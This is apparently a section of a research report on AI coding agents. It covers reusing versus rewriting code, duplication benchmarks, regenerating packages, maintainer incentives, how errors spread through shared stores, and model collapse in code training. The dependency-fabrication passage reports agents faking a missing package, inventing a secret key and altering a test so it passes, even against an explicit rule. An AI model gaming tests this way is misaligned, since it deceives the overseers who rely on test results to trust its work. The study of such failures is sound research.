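A repository speeds up later work only if agents use what is in it. An agent that needs a date converter can look for an existing one or write its own, and writing one takes less time as models get better at programming. Storing some kinds of code for later agents could therefore become less useful, even as agents publish more of it.

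### The costs of reusing and rewriting

Reuse saves time when finding, checking and adapting existing code is faster than writing and testing new code. In an invented example, an agent needs 2 minutes to find `fixdates` and 4 minutes to check it and adapt it to new files. A new converter would take 20 minutes to write and 4 to test, so reuse saves 18 minutes. If a better model writes code ten times as fast and nothing else changes, a new converter takes 2 minutes to write and 4 to test, and reuse saves no time.

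Faster writing also discourages searching, because an agent has to search before it knows whether a suitable script exists. With the slower model, finding a script cuts the work from 24 minutes to 4, so a 2-minute search is worthwhile if it has more than a 10% chance of success. With the faster model, finding a script saves only 2 minutes, so even a search that was certain to succeed would save no time overall.

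Better models also search and read faster. If every step sped up equally, the choice between reusing and rewriting would stay the same, so the effect on that choice depends on how much faster writing gets compared with finding and checking existing code.

Some items barely get cheaper at all. Suppose the rainfall agents have also found good settings for a flood model by running simulations against thirty years of river records, which took 3,000 minutes. In the same invented units:

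| Item | Reuse | New, slower model | New, faster model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date converter | 2 + 4 = 6 minutes | 20 + 4 = 24 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Flood model settings | 2 + 30 = 32 minutes | 20 + 3,000 = 3,020 | 2 + 3,000 = 3,002 |

Code and findings stay worth keeping if they took a long search, costly experiments or difficult verification. The arrangement of 604 spheres from EinsteinArena, for example, was hard to find, but software can check it. A record of failed experiments saves later agents from running them again. Encryption code that experts have examined for years is valuable mainly because of that examination, which an agent can't reproduce by writing similar code in an hour.

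This comparison leaves out later costs. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) give a fuller comparison for organisations choosing between buying software and having agents build it. They include the costs of writing the code, verifying it, moving to the new software, hosting and maintenance, plus the expected cost of failures. They note that better agents may reduce the cost of writing code without reducing the other costs.

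Maintenance matters especially when agents write the same function several times in one codebase. For example, if a weather station changes its date format, somebody has to update every copy of the function that reads those dates. The agent that wrote the extra copy usually doesn't have to do that work, so it may write code again even when reusing it would mean less work overall.

### Libraries in everyday coding

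Agents use a lot of existing code. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests by five coding agents. The agents added an import of at least one library, a collection of ready-made code, in 29.5% of the pull requests, but added a new dependency, an outside package the project had not used before, in only 1.3%.

At least 94% of the pull requests that imported an outside library added no new dependency, so agents mostly worked with what a project already had. Twist and Zhang suggest that trouble installing packages may be one reason. The true rate of library use is higher than the measured 29.5%, because an agent can call a library that a file already imports. Twist and Zhang also point out that nobody has established how often a good programmer should import a library, so we can't tell from these rates whether agents reuse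 too little.

Amplifying tested the choice more directly in February 2026 by giving Claude Code 2,430 open-ended requests that named no tools. Claude Code wrote its own solution in 252 of 2,073 recorded choices (12%) and chose an existing product in the rest. It wrote its own solution more often than it chose any single product.

Agents may not be weighing trade-offs when they choose between reusing code and writing it again. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, note that in the same test, one database library completely replaced another when the model version changed. This suggests that training shaped the choice more than a stable judgement of quality did. They plan an experiment that varies agents' instructions, for example by telling them to prefer existing libraries or custom code.

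### RepoReuse

Models can easily recall popular libraries, but an agent usually has to search for functions inside a particular project. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RepoReuse, a benchmark that measures whether agents find and use such functions.

RepoReuse has 75 tasks based on five established Python libraries. Each task has five turns, and in each turn the agent adds a file with about three new functions. Every turn starts a new session, but the files from earlier turns stay in the project. From turn 2, the instructions list the agent's earlier functions, explain how to call them and encourage reuse. The instructions never name the library functions that would help, so the agent has to find those itself.

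A model wrote a reference solution for each turn, and the functions it calls are the "targets". The reuse rate is the share of targets that the agent's new code also calls. From turn 2 onward, each turn has an average of 1.9 targets from the library and 2.4 from the agent's own earlier work. Ma and colleagues also recorded whether the agent read any part of each target during the turn, which distinguishes functions it never found from those it saw but didn't use.

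A target counts as rewritten if the new code does not call it but appears to repeat its work, meaning that the new code calls at least 80% of the functions that the target calls. This test applies only to targets that call at least three functions.

They tested four models in two harnesses, for a total of 3,000 turns. Averaged over the eight combinations, the results were:

| Measure | Turn 1 | Turn 5 |
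|---|---|---|
| Relevant library functions that agents read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Relevant library functions that agents reused | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Agents' own earlier functions that they reused | 83.9% (turn 2) | 69.1% |
| Tasks containing a rewritten function | 13.8% | 50.8% |

Pass rates barely moved, so somebody who looked only at the tests would have missed these changes.

Reuse fell much less than reading did. Agents called library functions almost as often in turn 5 as in turn 1, and Ma and colleagues think the agents had probably seen how to call these functions in their own earlier code. If so, reading less was a sensible way to avoid repeating work.

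The fall in agents' reuse of their own functions is more worrying, because they had no trouble finding them. With every combination of model and harness, agents read some or all of at least 98.9% of these functions. In turn 4 of one task, an agent wrote a function that centred values by subtracting their group's average. In turn 5, when it had to summarise centred values, it read the whole function but then wrote the same logic again in a 262-line file. The reference solution called the earlier function and needed 68 lines. Both versions passed all ten tests.

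Some of the decline may have good explanations. By turn 5, an agent has about twelve earlier functions to choose from instead of three. Some of those functions may be faulty, because failed work stayed in the project. Agents passed every test in only 28% to 72% of turns, depending on the combination. An agent that notices a fault has good reason to write something new. The reference solution is also only one way to do the job, so an agent that doesn't call a target hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

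The rise in duplication doesn't show that agents duplicated code more often as projects grew. Once a task contains a rewritten function, Ma and colleagues count it as duplicated in every later turn, so the figure can never fall. If 13.8% of tasks gained a rewritten function in each turn, independently of the other turns, about 52% would contain one after five turns. The observed figure is 50.8%, so duplicates accumulated at a fairly steady rate.

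### A short list works better than full source code

What agents are told about their earlier work made a large difference in RepoReuse. With Qwen3.7-plus in the OpenCode harness, Ma and colleagues compared three versions of the instructions:

| What the instructions contained | Own functions reused | Library functions reused | Files opened per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about earlier turns | 30.0% | 58.9% | 27.7 |
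| A list of earlier functions and how to call them | 67.8% | 50.5% | 13.5 |
| The full source code of earlier turns | 29.2% | about 50% | not much different from the list |

The last entry is an inference from the number of lines agents viewed per turn, which was 567 with the full source code and 576 with the list.

The list more than doubled reuse of the agents' own functions, while the full source code didn't help. Unlike the source code, the list came with specific encouragement to reuse the functions, which may explain part of the difference. All three versions included a general suggestion to reuse existing modules where it made sense.

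However, agents with the list opened half as many files as agents that knew nothing of earlier turns, and they reused fewer library functions. A short index makes what it covers easy to find, but it can also stop agents from looking for anything else, so an index for a shared repository has to be fairly complete.

Instructions may not be enough to keep a growing codebase tidy. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), agents repeatedly extended their own programs as requirements changed. Redundancy grew faster in their code than in a sample of existing Python projects. Prompts could improve the code at the start but did not stop it from deteriorating.

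### Duplication in real pull requests

Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for the same problem in real projects. They converted each new function in a pull request into an embedding, compared it with every function already in the project, and recorded the highest similarity. The average was 0.2867 for agents' pull requests and 0.1532 for people's.

This is limited evidence of duplication because it comes from 617 pull requests to a single Python project, crewAI. Functions can also be similar without one being a copy of the other. Because the score uses the closest match among all the new functions, a pull request that adds more functions will tend to score higher, even if its author reuses code just as well.

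In a larger set of 3,858 pull requests, reviewers' comments on agents' work were generally more neutral or positive than those on people's work. Huang and colleagues think reviewers may overlook duplication because the code looks plausible and works. They may well be right, but they did not test whether reviewers reacted differently to the pull requests with the most duplication.

### Replacing shared packages with generated code

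If writing code becomes easy enough, developers could generate replacements for the packages their projects now share with others. Singla and Davis (2026) propose doing this when a project uses only a small part of a package. An agent finds every place where the project calls the package, writes local code that does only what those calls need, and removes the package.

Singla and Davis base their case on the problems that packages can bring. A package often depends on other packages, an update can break the project, and attackers use packages to spread malicious code. They cite the security company Sonatype, which counted more than 454,000 new malicious packages in 2025.

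In one experiment, Claude Opus replaced each of nine JavaScript and TypeScript packages in 20 projects. Of the 64,634 tests and other checks that passed before the change, 99.8% still passed afterwards. The replacements exposed 93% fewer functions and other components than the original packages. One replacement, for a package that generates random identifiers, was about ten lines long.

Everything still worked in 166 of the 180 cases (92%), which is the more useful figure for a project deciding whether to switch. In the other 14, agents usually handled the common uses but missed unusual ones, such as the rules for comparing pre-release version numbers. Even a perfect score doesn't prove that a replacement is equivalent, because the agent could use the project's checks to revise its code, and those checks may omit inputs that the project will receive later.

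### What the zero-dependency study adds

Ding and Stevens (2026), in *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, test more broadly how well generated code can replace packages. With help from language models, they produced 44 Python modules that use only the standard library that comes with the language. Most of the modules imitate a popular package, and all passed tests developed alongside them.

Nineteen modules also ran more than twice as fast as the originals, often because they left out general-purpose layers that the task didn't need. Six consistently ran at less than half the speed of the originals, which use compiled code for their heaviest calculations. The pure-Python encryption module was 300 to 17,000 times slower than the package it imitated, but a version that called encryption software already on the computer was faster than the package.

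Simple modules typically took about 10 minutes and one to three attempts by the model. The largest took more than an hour, and a person always had to help design them. Regenerating small utilities therefore already takes little time and effort, but large systems take more.

Ding and Stevens also ran tests that people had written and that the models had not seen while generating the code:

| Job of the module | Unseen tests passed |
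|---|---|
| Reading YAML, a format for structured data | 67 of 67 |
| Reading settings files | 53 of 56 |
| Converting Markdown, a text format | 80 of 110 |
| Retrying failed operations | 7 of 36 |
| Locking files | 0 of 13 |

Many of these failures came from mismatched names and interfaces rather than faulty behaviour. In 33 of 40 modules, the tests expected names that the specification did not require. Such mismatches matter a great deal for code that other projects are supposed to use without changes, but less for Singla and Davis's proposal, because their agent can also edit the code that calls the replacement.

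The results support regenerating code for small, stable jobs with good tests, but not replacing packages in general. Ding and Stevens recommend keeping a package when a project needs its compiled code or a broad range of its features.

### Shared fixes and shared trust

A widely used package also lets projects share the work of finding and fixing faults. When one user reports a fault and a maintainer fixes it, every project can get the fix by updating. Singla and Davis acknowledge that a regenerated copy loses this benefit. It reflects what was known about the package when the agent wrote the copy, so somebody has to watch for later fixes and decide whether the copy needs them.

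Sharing code can save a lot of checking even if writing it takes no effort. Suppose that checking some security code thoroughly takes 40 hours, and that each project needs one hour to check that it is using the shared version correctly. For 100 projects, sharing takes 140 hours. If each project generates its own version and checks it just as thoroughly, the total is 4,000 hours. In practice, most projects would probably check their versions less thoroughly.

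Sharing code also concentrates risk, because an attacker who takes over one package can reach every project that installs the altered version. The 39 packages that Ding and Stevens replaced brought in 88 distinct packages, and an attacker could have targeted any of the 128 accounts that maintained them. Which risk is greater depends on the code. A ten-line identifier generator is easy to check and would benefit little from future fixes, while encryption software benefits much more from having many people examine the same code.

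Generated code can itself be shared. Ding and Stevens publish their modules in a collection, with one command to copy a module into a project and another to fetch updates. Projects that use the collection avoid installing outside packages but still benefit from other people's checks and fixes.

### How AI use could reduce what people share

People may have less reason to maintain shared packages, even if agents keep using them. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) models this problem for open-source software. In the paper, "vibe coding" means building software through an AI agent that selects and combines packages, often without the user reading their documentation or contacting their maintainers.

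In the model, AI has two opposing effects. It makes packages easier to use, which makes new software cheaper to build. But maintainers often benefit from direct contact with users, who may hire them, buy related products or add to their reputation. When an agent reads the documentation for the user, the maintainer may get none of these benefits.

Let v be the share of package use that goes through AI. The model writes the maintainer's reward per user as

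π = π₀(1 − v)

where π₀ is the reward when everybody uses packages directly. The number of packages that developers share is proportional to π/τ, where τ is the cost of preparing and maintaining a package for others. If τ stays the same and 70% of use goes through AI, the reward falls by 70%, and so does the number of shared packages.

Easier use multiplies each package's usefulness by (1 − v)^(−1/θ), where θ measures how readily people switch between direct and AI-assisted use. With θ = 3, each package becomes about 49% more useful, which alone would make new software about 12% cheaper to develop. But developers also build on existing packages, and far fewer of those packages now exist. With Koren and colleagues' preferred values, their formulas imply that development becomes about 16% more expensive overall and that users' total benefit falls by about 36%.

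These results depend on the assumption that maintainers earn only from direct users. If people who use packages through AI also bring in money, or if maintainers have other income, sharing need not decline. In the same 70% example, Koren and colleagues calculate that people using packages through AI would have to bring in at least 84% as much money as direct users to keep as many developers creating packages as before. Alternatively, at least 84% of maintainers' income would have to come from sources that don't depend on how people use the package, such as grants.

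Some evidence supports the assumption. Tailwind CSS, a package for designing web pages, has become more popular, but its creator reported in January 2026 that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by nearly 80%. This is only one business, and many people share code for reasons other than money. Koren and colleagues include reputation in the reward, but a developer who shares a tool because it was useful may not need much attention from users.

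The model also treats τ, the cost of sharing a package, as fixed, although AI agents could lower it by writing documentation, fixing faults and answering questions. The number of shared packages depends on π/τ, so it would stay the same if this cost fell by the same proportion as the reward, π. On the other hand, the model assumes that agents keep using shared packages. If they replaced packages with generated code, maintainers could lose users altogether.

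So far, developers are publishing more packages. Malo and colleagues found that the number of new packages on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages, grew by an average of 23% a year after February 2025, up from 1% a year over the previous two years or so. Growth also sped up among projects that published a second version within 90 days. The model could still be right, because it concerns what happens after maintainers have had time to respond to lower rewards. New packages can also keep appearing while older ones that many projects depend on lose their maintainers.

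## How errors pass from one agent's work to another's, and what catches them

An agent that reuses a script or a finding also takes on its errors, and small errors could build up. Clark calculates that if each generation of AI systems keeps 99.9% of what was right in the one before, about 95% remains after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. Clark was writing about alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make AI systems behave as intended, but the same calculation applies to a shared repository in which each round of work corrupts one correct item in a thousand.

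### How checking changes the result

The calculation assumes that nobody ever corrects an error. In practice, agents and people can check new work before they store it, and they can also repair faults that are already in the store. If each generation spoils 0.1% of the correct items, checking has these effects:

| What the check does | Correct after 50 generations | Correct after 500 |
|---|---|---|
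| Nothing | 95.1% | 60.6% |
| Catches half of new errors | 97.5% | 77.9% |
| Catches 90% of new errors | 99.5% | 95.1% |
| Repairs 1% of stored faults in each generation | 96.1% | 90.9% |
| Repairs 10% of stored faults in each generation | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Checking only new work slows the decline but doesn't stop it, because any error that gets past the check stays in the store for good. Stopping the decline requires repairing old faults too. If each generation spoils a share e of the correct items and repairs a share r of the faulty ones, the correct share settles at r/(r + e), which is about 91% when r is 1% and e is 0.1%. Even a weak check is therefore valuable if people keep applying it to the whole store.

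The calculation also treats errors as independent, but they often aren't. If `fixdates` swaps days and months, everything that agents calculate from its output is wrong too. A checker may also share the author's blind spots, particularly if both run on the same model. Suppose a fifth of errors fall in those shared blind spots, and a check catches none of them but 90% of the rest. It then catches 72% of errors overall, and 87% of the store is correct after 500 generations instead of 95%.

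### Wrong findings taken as true

Errors in an agent's memory tend to stay there. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors during long dialogues, and 80% of the distorted records remained at the end. The errors raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the distorted record.

In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had teams of six agents read sources, some of them false, and propose claims for a shared memory. Another agent then answered questions using only that memory. When the memory held a false claim and nothing that contradicted it, this agent repeated the claim 97% to 99% of the time. Because the agent had no other information, the result mostly shows how much its answers depend on what gets into the memory.

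Counting how many agents agree was a poor way to decide which claims to admit, because agents restate what they have read and a copy can look like a second piece of evidence. With one of the four models tested, a majority vote admitted every false claim. Requiring two independent sources kept out 69% to 88% of false claims, but also 87% to 95% of true ones. The best rule admitted only claims whose source had an "authoritative" label. Under it, 6% to 9% of answers repeated a falsehood, compared with 22% to 47% under the other rules that let the agent answer at all. But the rule depends on the labels being right, and in one type of scenario it produced no correct answers.

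Agents can also pass on a false belief before anyone notices it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between the original error and the first visible symptom. In the most common pattern, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. In 90% of the failed runs of one system, Magentic-One, the record already contained evidence against the error, but no agent had used it.

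Sharing notes can help agents catch errors when they make different mistakes. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that learn to build towers in a simulated world and keep notes on what works. One of the weakest builders wrote that placing blocks doesn't stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. Other agents had recorded different false beliefs or none, so comparing notes might have exposed the mistake, but the paper leaves that test for future work.

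### Code that works in one place

Code can pass its tests on one computer and fail on the next because it relies on software that only the first one has. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) measured this with Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist. Each agent wrote programs for 50 tasks in four languages and listed the packages each program needed. The researchers then ran every program in a fresh container with only the language's basic tools installed.

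Claude Code had both the lowest and the highest share of programs that ran at the first attempt, with 18% in Java and 96% in JavaScript. Gemini was weakest in Python, at 32%, and strongest of the three agents in C++, at 80%. After the researchers passed error messages back to the agents for up to ten rounds, 94% to 100% of the programs ran. In 28 of its 32 initial failures in C++, Claude Code had assumed that a system library was already installed, and it fixed all 28. The agents mostly knew how to fix these faults but needed to see the code fail in the environment where it would be used.

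Vangala and Malik also ran Claude Code three times on each task. It never listed the same set of packages all three times, in any language. A security review of one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, which is a reason to store and reuse a checked version instead of generating the program again.

Instructions can go wrong in a similar way when the software they describe changes. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) points out that an outdated skill may produce no error message, so a system that repairs skills only after a failure may not repair it.

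### How often merged code needs a fix

Some faults are found only after they have entered a project. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for later pull requests that corrected work by five coding agents in popular open-source projects. Of 4,505 merged pull requests, 4.5% had a confirmed fix within 30 days, and about half of the fixes came in the first week. In a period with data on both agents and people, the rates were 3.7% for agents and 2.3% for people. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

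Agents opened 69.6% of the fixes to their own work, and people opened 27.4%. This is mildly encouraging, because agents do much of the repair work as well as the original work. But the study doesn't record who noticed each fault, and it may have been a user. It also counts only faults found and corrected within a month, so the true share of faulty pull requests is probably higher. The data end in July 2025 and may not reflect how newer agents perform.

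### Gains from exploiting the measure

An agent can also pass a test without doing what the test was supposed to check. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) gave agents software projects to set up, each requiring a package the agents had no legitimate way to get. The right response was to report the problem. Instead, an agent using Qwen3.5 Plus in a system called SetupX faked the package in all 16 runs where no rule forbade it, and the tests passed.

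Matter then added an explicit rule to the prompt, and the agent still faked the package in 15 of 24 runs. In one altered project, it couldn't find a secret key, so it invented one and changed the test to expect it. SetupX and a second system, Repo2Run, mostly recorded faked setups as successes. If an agent stored such a setup, later agents could build on a fake that does none of the real package's work.

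The most effective remedy combined the rule with a clear way to stop and report the problem. In a simple harness that Matter built, agents given both didn't cheat in any of 16 runs. Repo2Run also needed a prompt that put less emphasis on passing tests. This suggests that agents sometimes cheated because the harness gave them no acceptable way to fail.

### Packages that don't exist

Models sometimes recommend packages that nobody has published. An attacker can publish harmful code under one of these names, and anyone who follows the recommendation may install it. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked five models for code 199,840 times and checked the package names against the live Python and JavaScript registries. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions referred to packages that did not exist. An earlier study of models from 2023 and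 2024 found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

Different models often make the same errors. All five models invented the same 104 names, which make up less than 5% of the distinct invented names but 42% of the invented mentions. A second model checking the first would therefore miss many of these errors.

Abuse seems to be much rarer than the opportunity for it. Over about six months, somebody registered 25 of the 2,282 invented package names. Churilov found a record of malware for one of the 25 but didn't inspect the contents of most. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Churilov tested models answering from memory, and an agent that looks packages up should invent fewer names.

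Looking up a package in its registry takes very little effort and can catch some errors. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) built a check that compares every package an agent declares with the registry before the file is saved, and blocks nonexistent names and outdated versions. Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 29% of runs without the check, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%. When the check blocked an outdated version, they switched to the latest one in 93% and 96% of cases, respectively. This kind of check can't recognise a harmful package that somebody has registered, because the package does exist.

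### Harmful and overpowered skills

A skill can do more damage than a wrong fact, because an agent follows it with all the access its user has granted. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,309 skills from two marketplaces and judged 206 malicious and 132 suspicious, together 5.4%. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were openly published tools for attacking computer systems, which security testers also use, so the share designed to deceive users is smaller.

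Far more skills could do harm if they contained a mistake or somebody tampered with them. Seven in ten had at least one capability the researchers considered elevated, such as running commands or reading passwords. Authors can list the tools a skill uses, but only 770 did, and 59% of those lists left out something the skill could do. Of the 2,871 skills that relied on other packages, 99% did not specify an exact version for at least one of them, so a skill that is safe today could change without its author doing anything.

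These figures come from a company's own scanner, which nobody outside the company has evaluated. Repeat scans gave the same verdict 84% of the time. Pandey and colleagues also left out the most and least popular skills. But people who read 140 randomly chosen skills that the scanner had passed found no threats, so the scanner probably doesn't miss many.

### What each kind of check can catch

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
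|---|---|---|
| Tests | Behaviour that differs from what the test's author expected | Cases without a test, other environments, and fakes that satisfy the test |
| Proof checker | Any gap in the reasoning | A theorem or definition that doesn't mean what its author intended |
| Hidden evaluation | Work tailored to the visible tests | Anything the evaluation doesn't cover |
| Human review | Wrong aims, poor design and suspicious behaviour that nobody thought to test for | Faults in plausible work, and much of the material when there is too much to read |
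| Record of origin | Copies that look like independent evidence, and copies that need a fix | Whether the original was right |

Tests are the most widely used of these checks, and how much they catch depends on how closely they resemble real use. Matter cites an evaluation in which 90% of projects passed a check that scanned the code for missing packages, but only 38% passed when the software had to load them. Hidden evaluations can reveal such gaps, but only while they stay hidden. In another study that Matter cites, a hidden test tried to run an experiment from each project's research paper. Of 181 failures, 102 occurred because the agent had stopped after its own checks, which didn't cover the whole task.

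Human review is the most flexible check but is often missing. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study that found no recorded human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests. They also report that, within the same project, a pull request with ten times as many commits as another had about six times the odds of needing a fix, which may help reviewers decide where to look.

Records of origin make the other checks more useful, though they don't measure quality themselves. If a store records that five reports all derive from one experiment, a reader can count them as one. Origins are hard to reconstruct afterwards. In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (2026) used the histories of GitHub projects to work out who had copied skills from whom. For copies whose real source an installer had recorded, the reconstruction gave the date to within a week in 94.6% of cases but the right source in only 26.7%.

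### Why cheap checking helps a store to grow

Suppose agents add 100 items a day to a store. If each check takes a minute, one computer can check them all in under two hours and spend the rest of the day rechecking more than 1,300 older items. If each check takes an expert two hours, one expert can handle four items a day, and the backlog grows by 96 a day. The people running the store must then either turn away good work or let in unchecked work, as happened with the invented results in AgentRxiv's papers.

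Easy checks also make it more worthwhile for later agents to reuse results. An agent that can confirm a mathematical record in seconds doesn't need to trust whoever found it. If checking a finding would mean repeating a month of experiments, the agent must either take it on faith or ignore it. Collections of proofs, programs and scored solutions should therefore grow more reliably than collections of general research findings.

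People may choose a check because it is quick, even if it measures the wrong thing. Checking that a package name exists takes a moment, but somebody still has to find out whether the package is safe. Agents that produce thousands of items will find the weaknesses of a fixed test sooner than agents that produce ten. A store can reduce this risk by running quick checks on everything and slower ones on a random sample.

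### Whether reuse spreads fixes as well as faults

Wide reuse also gives people and agents more chances to notice a fault. If each use has a 1% chance of revealing it, ten uses will reveal it about 10% of the time and 300 uses about 95% of the time. A fault in a script that only one agent uses may never be noticed.

As with shared packages, one repair can then help every user, but only if it reaches their copies. Seddik traced about 2.2 million cases of a GitHub project acquiring a skill and found that only 20.9% of copies followed a later edit to their source. A study that Seddik cites found that 47% to 84% of copies of ordinary code files received security fixes. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because many edits to skills are minor and a security fix is urgent. If 300 projects copied a faulty skill and updated at the rate Seddik measured, about 237 would still have the fault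 after the skill's author fixed it.

Some owners may have good reasons not to update their copies. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) examined 689 copied skills that had changed both locally and at the source, and 62.3% had diverged from the source instead of adopting its changes. A project may have adapted the skill to its own work, and a skill that helps one model can make another perform worse. But without a version number or a record of origin, an owner can't easily tell a deliberate difference from a missed fix.

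Seddik recommends that projects link to a particular version of a skill instead of copying it, so they can find out about later fixes. Reviewers could also focus on the projects that others copy from most. In a test on later data, reviewing the 100 projects that Seddik's model ranked highest would have prevented 14.9% of new copies of high-risk skills, compared with 0.5% for the 100 projects with the most stars, GitHub's usual measure of popularity.

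## AI-written code and text as training data for later models

`fixdates` can influence AI systems that never open it. If a developer trains a new model on data that includes the institute's repository, the script is one of millions of files that shape the model's weights, and it makes the model very slightly more likely to write date converters the same way.

An agent chooses the tools it calls and benefits from them within minutes. Code used as training data takes months to affect a model, and usually nobody selects it file by file. The developer picks a whole source, such as public code on GitHub, and filters it by general rules. Unless the developer removes duplicates, a script that people have copied a thousand times may therefore influence the model more than a better one that nobody copied. Fixing the script in its repository doesn't change models already trained on the old version.

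### How rare cases disappear

Models trained on the output of earlier models can gradually lose parts of the original data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues called this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024).

Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 scripts for reading dates, and only one handles dates written as week numbers, such as 2026-W14. The model learns the proportions perfectly, so each script it writes has a 1-in-1,000 chance of handling week numbers. It writes 1,000 new scripts, and the next model trains only on those. The chance that none of them handles week numbers is 0.999 to the 1,000th power, or about 37%. If that happens, the format is lost permanently, because it won't appear in any later model's training data. Even if two or three of the new scripts happen to handle week numbers, the format can still be lost in a later generation.

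| Scripts that handle the format at the start | Format gone after 1 generation | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1,000 | 37% | 84% | 96% |
| 10 of 1,000 | Under 0.01% | 18% | 68% |

Common formats hardly change at first, so an average test score would reveal little. Shumailov and colleagues show that if this simplified process continues long enough, every script ends up using the same format. A format that starts with 60% of the scripts has a 60% chance of being the one that remains. Real models also make errors when they fit the data, which can speed up the loss of formats.

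In their main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that dataset, and repeated the process for nine generations. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text less well, was 34 after training on the original text and rose by roughly 20 to 28 points over the later generations. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance declined only slightly.

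### Keeping the old data

Developers usually keep their old data when they collect more. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained successive generations of small language models on simple children's stories, either replacing the data each generation or adding to it. Error on real test stories grew from one generation to the next when the data was replaced, but stayed the same or fell when new data was added to the old. The larger training set didn't fully explain the difference, because models still got worse when trained on equally large sets of purely synthetic stories.

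A simple linear model gives the reason. With replacement, each generation adds the same amount of error. With accumulation, the error added by generation i is proportional to 1/i², because new mistakes make up a smaller and smaller part of the data. The sum of 1/i² never exceeds about 1.64, however many generations there are. If a single round of fitting adds one unit of error, the totals are:

| Data for each generation | Error after 10 generations | After 100 |
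|---|---|---|
| The latest synthetic data only | 10 | 100 |
| Synthetic data only, but more of it each time | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| The original data and everything since | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Accumulation worked less well in an experiment with images of faces, where the error still rose slowly and later models stopped producing details such as glasses.

By contrast, *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concluded that synthetic data does lasting harm unless its share of the training set shrinks towards zero. The two results are compatible because *Strong Model Collapse* compares a mixed dataset with an equal amount of real data, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error keeps growing. A model can be worse than one trained only on real data without getting worse in every generation. *Position* (2025), a paper on what "model collapse" means, points out that when synthetic data accumulates at a steady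 rate, the share of real data falls towards zero, but that this doesn't make collapse inevitable.

*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that keeping the original data while adding AI-written data can prevent collapse for sufficiently well-behaved models, but it also finds models that collapse anyway. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) notes that formal analyses follow a single chain of models, whereas thousands of real models add to and draw from the same pool of data. A date format that one model no longer produces could survive in another's output, but one model's mistakes could also spread to many others. It is fairly well established that keeping the original data usually prevents a runaway decline, but it is still unclear how much quality a model loses when AI-written data replaces human data.

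### Collapse in code models

Models trained on code show the same decline when no new human-written code is added to the training data. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) repeated Shumailov and colleagues' experiment using Python programs and found that each generation's output was less probable under the original model than the previous generation's.

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, tested whether filtering helps. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on the selection. The fixed filters checked that a program compiled, or that it was long enough and not too repetitive. In self-review, the model scored its own programs and kept the top quarter. The table shows how often the models solved problems from HumanEval+, a set of short programming exercises:

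| Model | At the start | After 5 rounds, no filter | Best fixed filter | Best self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

No filter prevented the decline. Requiring programs to compile raised the share of selected programs that ran from 33.4% to 89.8% with the Qwen model, but the model still lost most of its ability. A program can compile and still be wrong, such as a version of `fixdates` that swaps days and months.

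Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs an outside check instead of the model's own review. Their scores don't clearly support this, since self-review did best with three of the four models on this test. Their mathematical argument is more convincing. Filtering weights each program's share of the training data by its chance of acceptance. Suppose 40% of a model's programs are right. A check that accepts 90% of the right programs and 10% of the wrong ones raises the right programs' share to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06), or 86%. A reviewer that accepts 95% of both kinds leaves that share at 40%. A model that reviews its own work can drift towards accepting everything, and in the clearest case, the scores a model gave its own programs rose while the programs got worse.

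These models were small and trained only on their own output, so the experiment is much closer to replacing real data than to how developers actually build training sets. Some of the loss may come from further training itself rather than from the synthetic data. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) warns that comparing a model with its starting version includes the effects of any further training, and recommends training a parallel series of models on fresh real data as a control.

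### What is known about real training sets

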